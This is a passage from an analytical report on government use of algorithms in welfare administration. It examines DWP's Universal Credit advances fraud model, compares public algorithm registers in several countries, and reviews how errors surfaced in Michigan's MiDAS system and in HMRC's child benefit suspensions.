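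The published description can't be complete. If DWP had simply pooled two equal halves, the ratio could never exceed 2, because the fraud rate in the pooled sample would be half the rate among high-risk requests even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. DWP may have weighted the halves, or "equal proportions" may mean that it drew the same percentage of high-risk and low-risk requests, which would make the sample resemble requests in general.

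If the combined sample does represent all requests, the ratio reveals more than DWP has stated, because:

share of fraud caught = ratio × share of requests flagged

In the invented example, the ratio is 11.1 and the model flags 6.3% of claims, so it catches 70% of the fraud. DWP withholds the number of requests that its model flags, but its figures by age put an upper limit on it. The model was 49.24 times as likely to flag claimants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44. It can't have flagged more than 100% of the older group, so it flagged at most about 2% of the younger group. DWP also gives ratios for the other age groups and says that the 35 to 44 group made the most requests. Together, these figures imply that the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests, and so caught at most about 12% of the fraud.

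That ceiling depends on the sample being representative and on counting an official's refusal as proof of fraud, as DWP does. The model could still be useful if it finds only a small share of the fraud, since other controls may catch some of the rest. But "three times more effective" suggests that the model finds most of the fraud, which it probably doesn't.

DWP gives no sample size or confidence interval for the ratio. If officials had found 87 frauds in 300 high-risk requests and 30 in a separate random sample of 300, the ratio would also be 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.0 to 4.3. The department's real samples may be much larger, in which case the interval would be narrower and the department would lose nothing by publishing it.

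Random selection is also an easy standard to beat. A short list of rules written by experienced fraud officers might do as well as the model, and comparing the model only with random selection can't rule that out.

### Who the model flagged

DWP compared groups by relative likelihood, the rate in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group. It called a difference "notable" if this ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. A correct referral is a flagged request that an official then refused.

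| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
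| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. DWP tested this with 95% confidence intervals but didn't publish them. It advises caution about the oldest group, which made up 0.1% of the requests because people over 65 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

DWP accepted that the results for older claimants were a problem. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of the older group's referrals were correct. Whatever the model's precision, the older claimants were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be flagged for requests that officials then approved.

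Nationality is harder to judge. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, which suggests that the model wasn't simply flagging non-UK nationals on weaker evidence. But non-UK nationals were still about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged and then cleared. The equal success rate also depends on officials' decisions being correct. If officials refuse honest applicants more often when they have foreign documents, because those documents are harder to verify, the model will look more accurate for non-UK nationals than it is.

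DWP treated the results for couples as good because both figures were below 1, a test that doesn't account for how far below 1 they were. Referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, yet the model referred couples nearly as often. On the second measure, couples did worse than the 55 to 65 age group, whose result DWP counted as a failing. The gap for couples deserves the same investigation as the gap for older claimants, although it doesn't prove that the model applied a stricter standard to couples, because fewer of the couples it flagged may have had very high scores.

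Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. It used reported illness and couple status to learn more about the model, but warned that neither can stand in for disability or marriage. Currie and Spring report that an internal analysis from February 2024 had found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. They also cite a pre-launch fairness analysis that found signs of bias towards older claimants in some of the department's models, so DWP had evidence of at least part of the age problem before 2025.

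*What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International telling Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That is too strong, because the department could test for more. It could draw a few thousand requests at random, flagged and unflagged, and work hard to get answers from the people who made them, keeping those answers from anyone who decides claims. A small survey with a high response rate would be more useful than an optional questionnaire that many people skip.

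### What the model saved

In the department's December 2025 letter to Parliament, Schofield also disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years. Officials had refused about 7,000 requests that it flagged. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, estimated the savings since May 2022 at £4.4 million.

The average advance in 2024–25 was about £570, and 7,000 of those come to £4 million, so the savings figure seems to be little more than the total value of the refused requests. If so, it is probably too high. An advance is a loan that honest claimants repay out of later benefit payments, so refusing one to an honest person saves the state nothing. Refused claimants can also apply again, and some may have received the money later. However, the figure leaves out any savings from discouraging fraudsters from applying.

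DWP's counter-fraud work as a whole saved an estimated £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, according to the National Audit Office. The model accounted for about 0.1% of that.

The savings are also hard to compare with the size of the problem. DWP estimated losses on advances at between £0 and £60 million for 2024–25. Its assessment describes these losses as fraud and error, while Schofield's letter describes them as fraud. The model stopped less than £1.7 million a year. If £60 million still got through, that was under 3% of the losses that would have occurred without the model, but if nothing got through, it was all of them.

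DWP could probably narrow this uncertainty. It already has the fraud rate in its comparison sample, because it divided by that rate to get its ratio of 2.9. With the right weights, the same checks would give an estimate of fraud across all requests, with an uncertainty interval. The sample may be too small for a useful estimate, but publishing the result would show whether it is.

DWP knows how to do this kind of work. Davies (2026) explains in *Report on Accounts* that it estimates fraud and error in five or six benefits each year from statistical samples, which in 2025–26 covered 91% of benefit spending. Estimated overpayments of Universal Credit were 8.5% of spending, down from 9.7% a year earlier. Most of the fall came from less fraud over earnings. This illustrates the danger of inferring fraud on advances from wider figures, as DWP does, because the wider rate can fall for reasons unrelated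 to advances.

DWP also says that the model contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of advances fraud. The auditors' 2020 estimate was roughly £100 million to £150 million over 18 months, and by 2021–22 the department's own estimate was £20 million to £85 million a year, using a wider definition of fraud. The model went live only in May 2022, so it can't have caused that first fall. It may have contributed to the overall reduction, but judging by the direct savings, its contribution was small.

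### Was it "reasonable and proportionate"?

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact" and that continued use was reasonable and proportionate. The second conclusion has some merit. An official makes every refusal without seeing the risk score, and a refused claimant can apply again. Before DWP had the model and its other data checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment before receiving an advance, which burdened far more honest people. Checking a request before payment also spares claimants the debt that follows when an agency pays first and checks later.

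The department also points out that flagged requests that officials approved took a median of one day longer to pay. This is reassuring about the typical case, but a median doesn't show how long the longest delays were. Someone who asks for an advance may have no money for food, so DWP should publish the delay for the slowest tenth of cases. It should also publish how many people the model flagged and officials then cleared. Without that number, nobody outside the department can weigh the harm to honest claimants against the savings.

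Judging whether the model is proportionate also requires a figure for its costs. Trendall reports that DWP didn't answer when journalists asked whether the savings had exceeded the money spent on the model. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP already runs other fraud controls on advances, so the relevant comparison is between those controls with and without the model. The department instead justified the model by rejecting two extremes, doing nothing and demanding full evidence from everyone. On the published figures, the model adds less than £1.7 million a year before costs.

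The results don't support the first half of the conclusion, that concerns are minimal. DWP found that the model worked poorly for everyone over 44, and it had no usable data on the eight protected characteristics other than age. Continued use might still be reasonable while the department fixes the model, particularly since few people are wrongly refused money if officials judge the flagged requests well. DWP hasn't published a check of whether they do.

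The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality in advances. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it sought assurances from the department and closed the case in August 2026 with no further action. A regulator can close a case for many reasons, so the closure isn't a finding that the model is fair.

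DWP had promised to retrain the model and test it again. In July 2026 it wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about a new effectiveness assessment, and the committee published the letter that September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The first assessment left out three numbers that are worth looking for in any new one: how many requests the model flagged, how many of the flagged requests officials refused, and how much fraud the random checks found.

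DWP is testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. A trial is the best time to set up a random comparison group, because officials are already reviewing claims in large numbers and the department can still reject the model if the results are poor.

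## What governments publish about their systems

Most governments don't require their agencies to publish which algorithmic systems they use or how often those systems are wrong. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that 18% (about 24) require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems, while 58% had a framework on AI transparency in general.

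The 18% is the share of countries that have a rule, whether or not agencies follow it. Across all topics in the index, researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active. The data stop at the end of September 2025, two months before Canada opened a national register.

Governments publish several kinds of documents about their AI systems. An algorithm register is a public list of the systems a government uses, with some facts about each. An impact assessment is a written analysis of a system's likely effects and risks, which officials normally complete before using it. A transparency statement describes an agency's use of AI as a whole. Someone deciding whether to trust a system needs these documents to show how often it is wrong, what it does badly and what nobody has tested.

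### Britain's transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on the government's website. The government first issued it in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. Clark (2025) explained in *Public Sector*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the duty covers every department and any separate public bodies attached to them that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. Councils and other bodies can publish records voluntarily.

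The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly, whether or not they use AI. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) lists some of the recorded tools, including one that pays energy rebates automatically and another that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The supercomputer that produces the weather forecast also has a record, although it makes no decisions about people.

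In *Public Sector*, another ministerial answer, Murray (2025) says departments must describe how the tool fits into a decision, what human oversight it gets, its technical specification and its risks. The British template also has room for performance figures, such as an error rate, but the agency chooses what to put there. DWP's record of its advances model, for example, doesn't compare the model's scores with outcomes. A department can also complete a record without mentioning tests it didn't run.

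The standard is government policy but is not backed by law. The government enforces it mainly through funding. Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Government Departments* that before a team receives funding for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), officials also check for compliance when they review digital spending above certain thresholds that is marked as AI.

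This gives departments a good reason to comply, but only for tools that need new money. A tool that a team built years ago, or that came free with existing office software, may never reach a spending review. A department that promises a record may also publish an inaccurate one. Clark told Parliament that the published records ensured safeguards, but that is too strong, because a record can only describe safeguards that people have to operate.

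### How complete the British records are

Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports that the government had published just seven records by March 2024. In a National Audit Office survey published that month, eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied. By the end of January 2025 there were 33 records, but ten came from local authorities that had no duty to publish. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in March 2025 that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

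The total reached 59 in early May 2025, and Clark put it at "over 70" that July, but in November Murray told Parliament that departments had published "over 36". Both statements are true if the total was above 70, but anyone reading the second would think the total was about 36.

The lower figure probably comes from the Government Digital Service's May article, which mentions 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies, a total of 36. Somebody may have mistaken this subtotal for the full count. No official has confirmed this, and the science department's 2026 letters to the Public Accounts Committee don't settle the matter. Mian (2026), the department's most senior official, wrote in July about digital skills and gave no count of records. Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the May letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Science,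 Innovation and Technology*, gives no count either.

Later figures are more consistent with the higher total. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports 125 records by April 2026. If the lower total was a mistake, it did little harm, but it reflects slightly badly on a transparency programme because anyone could have counted the records online.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many records there should be. Departments met their target of publishing a record for every tool in scope by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools they had identified by March that year. It also left out the separate public bodies, even though many have a duty to publish. The records miss any tool that a department adopted after March or failed to identify, so they can't be "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms,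 although Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes them that way.

When asked in early 2026 how many AI tools were in live use, Murray replied that no single reporting mechanism counts them all. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, answered a separate question about a register of AI systems across government by pointing to the transparency records. The 125 records could therefore cover nearly all the relevant tools or only a small part of them. An inspector could find out by choosing a few departments at random, listing all the software they use, and checking what share of the tools in scope have a record.

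### Canada's assessments and register

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment when they deploy an automated decision system and to publish the results. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people affected. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

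Officials complete the assessment before the system is used, so they can describe the risks they expect and the checks they plan, but they can't yet know how often the system will be wrong in operation. Readers who want that figure depend on the agency publishing it later.

The federal AI register opened in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. The researchers counted the answers in the fixed fields and then coded the written descriptions by hand, looking for what agencies left out as well as what they included. They studied the register itself, so the results don't show how well any of the systems work.

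Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, so most don't appear in the AI register. Some may have no AI to declare, but readers can't tell these from agencies that haven't reported. Of the systems listed, 86% were for internal use, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. About a fifth used personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries didn't specify what data the system used.

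The register has fields for a system's purpose, users, supplier, capabilities, data sources and results, but none specifically for errors or limits. Agencies often used the "results" field for benefits they hoped to achieve, such as shorter backlogs. Das and colleagues found that in some entries, agencies acknowledged uncertainty by calling the system a pilot or an experiment. In others, they stressed accuracy and reliability, even for tasks such as checking identity documents, where mistakes are likely. In a third group, they mentioned no risks or limits.

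The paper argues that by not mentioning errors, this last group implicitly shifts responsibility for them onto staff. That may read too much into a form, since an official who fills in only the boxes provided will leave out errors if there is no box for them, without necessarily meaning to hide anything. If so, the government could easily fix the omission by adding a few fields.

The lack of a published error rate matters much more for the border agency's name-searching tool than for a chatbot that helps civil servants find a policy document. The tool flags travellers and goods as high-risk, and it draws on 28 banks of personal information, the most of any system in the register.

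### Australian statements and the Dutch register

Since February 2025, Australia has required most central government bodies to publish a statement about their overall use of AI, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025 researchers searched the websites of all 173 bodies that had to publish a statement and found one for 101 of them. On that count, the other 72, or about 42%, had failed to comply nine months after the deadline.

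The true figure could be somewhat lower, because the researchers searched for obvious titles and would have missed a statement published under an unusual one, though a member of the public would probably have missed it too. A separate University of Sydney study reached a similar conclusion about access, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), an announcement by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

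Pan and colleagues then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by topic. Every statement discussed compliance with regulations and 92% described some kind of monitoring, but only 74% covered the effect on the public and 41% defined what the agency meant by AI. Agencies that described human oversight generally said that a person makes the final decision, without explaining how that person reviews the output or how often they depart from it. Because a statement covers the whole agency, it has no obvious place for a particular system's error rate.

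The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but their median score on a standard readability formula was at university level. The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5, to check whether each statement used simple words, and all 101 failed. That result deserves some caution because a researcher checked only ten of the model's assessments, and the wording that counted against agencies included ordinary verbs such as "assess" and "prepare".

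The definition of AI matters more than the wording of what agencies publish, because it determines which systems they include. Australian agencies generally follow the OECD's definition, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The Australian Taxation Office therefore states that it doesn't count rules-based analytics as AI. An agency using this definition could leave out a system like Robodebt, which ran on fixed rules. Pan and colleagues point out that if developers use data to find a rule and then write that rule into ordinary software, the system no longer counts as AI, even though it keeps any errors learned from the data.

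The Netherlands lists algorithms more broadly. Its national register opened in 2022 with no legal duty to publish, and some cities keep their own. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied one Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use and two the city had retired. One of the 18, Avola, was labelled high risk. It applies the written rules of welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible, and it wouldn't count as AI under the tax office's definition.

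Avola's entry covers the data it uses, the legal articles it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain. It also records that the city has assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights. This is useful to someone who wants to challenge a refusal. But when the researchers brought together eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen, the group identified dangers that the register alone didn't reveal, such as the system getting worse over time and people being unable to contest wrongful decisions.

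Eight people are too few to show how the public in general would read a register. However, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors had already found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues describe a common complaint that registers contain too little to be useful or are too technical for most people. Some critics would prefer registers written for ombudsmen, regulators and campaigners, who could use the detail on other people's behalf. That seems sensible for the technical parts, but it would be a poor reason to leave out a plain sentence on how often the system is wrong, which most people could understand.

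### American inventories and the European database

American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. A 2020 executive order first required these inventories, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The template for the 2024 inventory included questions about what kind of testing agencies had done and what risks they had identified for uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies could answer that they had done no testing, so this is one of the few forms designed to reveal missing tests, though it does not show the results of tests that were done.

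The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers will have to register these systems, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. The entries for policing, migration and asylum will go into a section that the public can't see.

The database was due to take effect in August 2026, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed those duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those used for benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

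On paper, this is the only scheme here that would routinely give readers an accuracy figure. The Act as adopted requires suppliers to include their instructions for use in the public entry, and the instructions must state the accuracy the supplier found in testing. But that figure may be a poor guide to any one agency's results, because base rates differ and a supplier selling to twenty countries can't account for every base rate in one manual.

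| Scheme | Systems covered | Nearest thing to an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK records | Tools that influence decisions or deal with the public | Room for performance figures |
| Canadian assessments | Automated decision systems | Expected risks and planned checks |
| Canadian register | AI in development or in use | "Results" field, often used for hoped-for benefits |
| Dutch registers | Algorithms, including fixed rules | List of completed assessments |
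| US inventories | AI uses | Kind of testing, for the riskier uses |
| Australian statements | An agency's AI, often without fixed rules | General description of monitoring |
| EU database, from December 2027 | High-risk AI | Supplier's tested accuracy |

An agency could fill in almost any of these forms truthfully without mentioning that it had never tested its system on disabled people. Adding a question about which groups and conditions the tests left out would fix much of this problem with little extra work.

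Registers may still do some good even if the public rarely reads them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research which found that registers have a "disciplinary effect" on the organisations that fill them in. Whoever writes an entry has to find out what the system does, who is responsible for it and whether anyone has assessed the risks. If they can't find out, the agency learns of the problem before a claimant does.

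### Reasons for withholding

Agencies have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* mentions danger to health and safety, harm to law enforcement, damage to commercial interests, and "gaming", in which people use their knowledge of a system to get a result they don't deserve.

If a benefits agency published that it checks every claim with a declared rent above £900 a month, some dishonest claimants would declare £890. Publishing that the system takes age into account would do much less damage, because claimants can't easily change their recorded date of birth. The risk of gaming therefore depends on how exact the information is and how easily people can change the facts it concerns.

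Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers too readily cite the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy. They don't count it as gaming when people use information to improve their real eligibility or to avoid an unjustified refusal. A claimant who sends receipts after learning that missing ones cause delays has helped the agency. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that an agency acts on the public's behalf but has its own interests, and that secrecy can hide a bad system as easily as it protects a good one. So they don't want agencies alone to decide what to keep secret.

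One proposal is for agencies to start by disclosing error rates and how these differ between groups, which its proponents consider safe to publish. If the errors are lopsided or fall much more heavily on one group, the law would presume that the agency must disclose more unless it can show why it shouldn't. More sensitive details could go only to particular audiences, such as a regulator.

Publishing a system's error rates and known limits is a good approach, but it can sometimes do harm. If an agency announced that its model catches only a tenth of fraud, some people might decide that cheating was worth the risk. Disclosing that the model is less accurate for older claimants warns honest people and their advisers, but disclosing that it can't detect a particular kind of forged payslip shows forgers how to get past it.

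So there is a case for telling only auditors and Parliament what a system misses, at least until the agency has fixed the weakness. That case doesn't apply to false positives, because knowing how many honest people a model flagged doesn't help a fraudster, and those people have the strongest claim to know the number.

Secrecy can also protect less than an agency thinks. DWP withholds the number of advance requests that its model flags, but its published comparisons by age may be enough to calculate a rough upper limit on the share of fraud the model catches. A determined fraudster could work out that limit, though most honest claimants would never try.

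Openness can also create security risks. Details such as the exact software version could help someone attack a system, and *Designing transparency for government AI* lists cyber threats among the things the British team has to weigh against openness. But performance figures are of little use to attackers. For example, the Home Office has published the share of AI interview summaries that its specialists rejected, which probably wouldn't help anyone break into the system.

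Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a supplier's code than for withholding an agency's test results. Cofone and Strandburg accept that exposing a real secret may discourage innovation, but add that disclosure can also help others build on an invention. An error rate that an agency measures on its own decisions does not reveal how the supplier built the product. British suppliers must already provide enough information for a transparency record, subject to exemptions for commercial sensitivity. An agency can avoid most disputes by putting the right to publish test results into the contract.

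Publishing a record takes work, because staff have to gather facts from several teams, get approval and keep the entry up to date. Publishing every document about a system would be a great burden, and some of those documents contain private data. For a weather supercomputer, even a short record may be more than anyone needs. But most of the work of reporting an error rate is in measuring it, and an agency that uses a system to refuse people money should be doing that anyway. Publishing the rate, or stating that it hasn't been measured yet, adds very little work.

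### DWP and the word "directly"

An agency's view of what it can safely disclose can change. In 2024 DWP withheld the results of its fairness analysis of the advances model, but in July 2025 it published results for the same model. Since DWP evidently came to find publication acceptable, it should have to explain why it still withholds other figures, such as the number of people flagged.

On 22 October 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that none of its models refers claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That wording does not rule out a model that helps choose which claims officials should review. In November, IBTimes UK reported, the department described a live test of such a model on existing Universal Credit claims.

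Both statements can be true. The model can select a claim for review, and an official can then examine it and pass it to fraud investigators if something looks wrong. No claim goes directly from the model to an investigator, so a competent official can clear an honest claimant before an investigation starts.

But the wording leaves out the model's influence on who gets investigated. Suppose officials review 1,000 claims selected by a model and refer 50 to investigators, then review 1,000 claims chosen at random and refer 10. A claim the model selected is five times as likely to be investigated. If many of those 50 claims turn out to be honest, the model contributed to the harm of investigating them, even though officials made every referral.

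A claimant who read only the October answer might reasonably conclude that software has no part in deciding who comes under suspicion. The department could prevent this misunderstanding without revealing what the model looks for. It could say that it is testing a model that helps choose claims for review, and that officials decide whether to refer a claim for investigation. It could then publish the number of claims the model selected and the numbers that officials went on to refer and to clear, with the same figures for claims chosen at random.

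## How mistakes are noticed, reported and put right

Restoring a benefit that was wrongly stopped takes more than a published error rate. Someone has to notice that the particular decision is wrong and get the mistake recorded. If software contributed, officials have to connect the mistake to the software, and someone with the authority to stop the system has to be told. The agency can then correct every affected case and tell the public. A fault can harm thousands of people even if each office involved does its own part competently.

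### Where the chain breaks

Claimants are well placed to notice a mistake because they know their own circumstances, but they often don't know that software was involved. Leslie's *Automated state decision-making* describes techniques that the Public Law Project developed to help lawyers work out whether automation affected a client. If lawyers need such techniques, most claimants have little chance of working it out themselves. Someone whose letter mentions only "our records" may assume that a clerk mixed up two files and ask the agency to correct the file. In *Modernising our processes*, New Zealand's welfare service, Work and Income, promises to tell people when it has used an automated process to make a decision about them.

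People don't complain about some errors. A fraudster whom a model missed will keep quiet, and a vulnerable debtor whom a model failed to identify doesn't know that the agency would have treated them differently if it had known.

A mistake may leave little trace even when someone notices it. If a claimant phones and an official restores the payment, the only record may be a changed entry in one file. Claimants also have no right of appeal against a suspension, according to the *Suspension and termination guide* for DWP staff, although they can go to court or ask the department to change it. Wrongful suspensions therefore don't show up in the count of successful appeals.

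Officials also tend to settle appeals one by one. A tribunal decides only the case before it, so an agency can pay the winner and keep applying the same faulty rule to everyone else. This happened when Australian officials ignored tribunal rulings against Robodebt. A caseworker who corrects one odd file a month can't tell that 200 colleagues are doing the same. An agency could spot the pattern by recording which system, version and data source contributed to each decision, and counting the reversals linked to each of them.

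Complaints also arrive late, so a new fault can stay hidden for months. Britain's Independent Case Examiner, who investigates complaints about the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), had warned the department about overpayments to students, and it acted. But according to the examiner's *ICE DWP annual report* for 2023–24, students kept bringing the same complaint the following year because complaints take time to reach the examiner.

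### Why complaints and appeals understate error

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Of the people affected, 400 realise something is wrong, 100 of those appeal, 50 persist until a hearing and 40 win. The agency records 40 overturned decisions, which looks like an error rate of 0.04% when the true rate is 1%.

The number of successful appeals can also rise when decisions are no worse than before. If the agency writes clearer letters and 800 people realise that something is wrong, successful appeals double to 80. Similarly, if people in one group are half as likely to appeal as people in another, the agency will see half as many mistakes among them, even if it treats both groups equally badly.

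### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the program searched claimants' records for discrepancies, flagged a person and generated a questionnaire. It then used logic trees, which are chains of fixed if-then rules, to decide whether the person had committed fraud, and it could go on to seize tax refunds and wages. Failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of one of the lawsuits over MiDAS.

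One cause of false findings was that employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency averaged them over the whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Averaging assigns about $460 of wages to every week, including the weeks without work, so an honest claim looks fraudulent. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In cases where staff had some involvement, averaging accounted for 72% of the findings that the agency had reversed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Journalists also obtained records that pointed to a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports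 that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told a claimant, Grant Bauserman, that he owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that he protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned his money. Most claimants never protested, because they learned of the finding only after the deadline for appeals, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The agency also failed to answer their calls.

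Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after nearly two years. It began checking earlier findings after federal officials raised concerns, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Of the first 22,427 cases reviewed, 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), which is where the often-quoted 93% error rate comes from.

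The full review covered more cases and produced a lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the findings in the 40,195 cases the program had decided alone, and 44% in the 22,589 cases it had passed to an investigator.

Together, that is about 44,000 reversals. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period. Even if every one of those appeals had exposed a false finding, there would have been about nine times as many false findings among people who never appealed.

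The agency said that in most reversals, people had received too much money but hadn't intended to cheat. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it may have cleared some people who did commit fraud. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped. But if the agency had to withdraw 44% of the findings that investigators had seen, their involvement was a poor safeguard.

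Compensation took much longer. The agency argued in court that Bauserman and the other claimants had sued too late and had other remedies. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without a fair process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

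The settlement over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024). Michigan Public (2022) reported that it excluded people from whom the state had first taken money before a certain date. The agency's own review covered 49,910 people, whether or not they had complained, and led to more than $20.8 million in refunds.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

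HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but many don't tell HMRC. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot in which the Home Office compared 200,000 claimants with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the data couldn't establish where anyone lived, because it included, for example, people who had booked a flight and then cancelled. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records and dropped cases where there were signs that the person was still working in Britain.

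According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the wider rollout too, but they weren't available in time. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office data also covered five years of absences instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and didn't notice until later. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. For travel to most European countries, it sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

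HMRC told the auditors that the suspensions weren't automated decision-making, because staff made each one by hand. But staff suspended payment as soon as they opened an enquiry, before hearing from the claimant, so the data match strongly influenced who lost money.

Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying in and out of Heathrow. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that HMRC wrote to him saying it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit. Other claimants had flown out and come home by ferry or train. People in Northern Ireland often fly back to Dublin and cross the land border, so the data contains no return flight to the UK. HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 (90%) of the 826 claimants it had investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible.

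HMRC learned of the problem mainly from phone calls. In the week beginning 15 September it handled 132, or 4 for every 100 open enquiries. Two weeks later it handled 1,131, or 13 per 100. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, and the rate had already reached 10 per 100 in August, so the warning was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. The number of complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise. By mid-October HMRC recognised that it had to act, and journalists and MPs were raising cases. Yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and didn't stop opening them until the end of the month.

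HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, set out how the cases ended in a letter to Parliament in September 2026:

| Position at the end of | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

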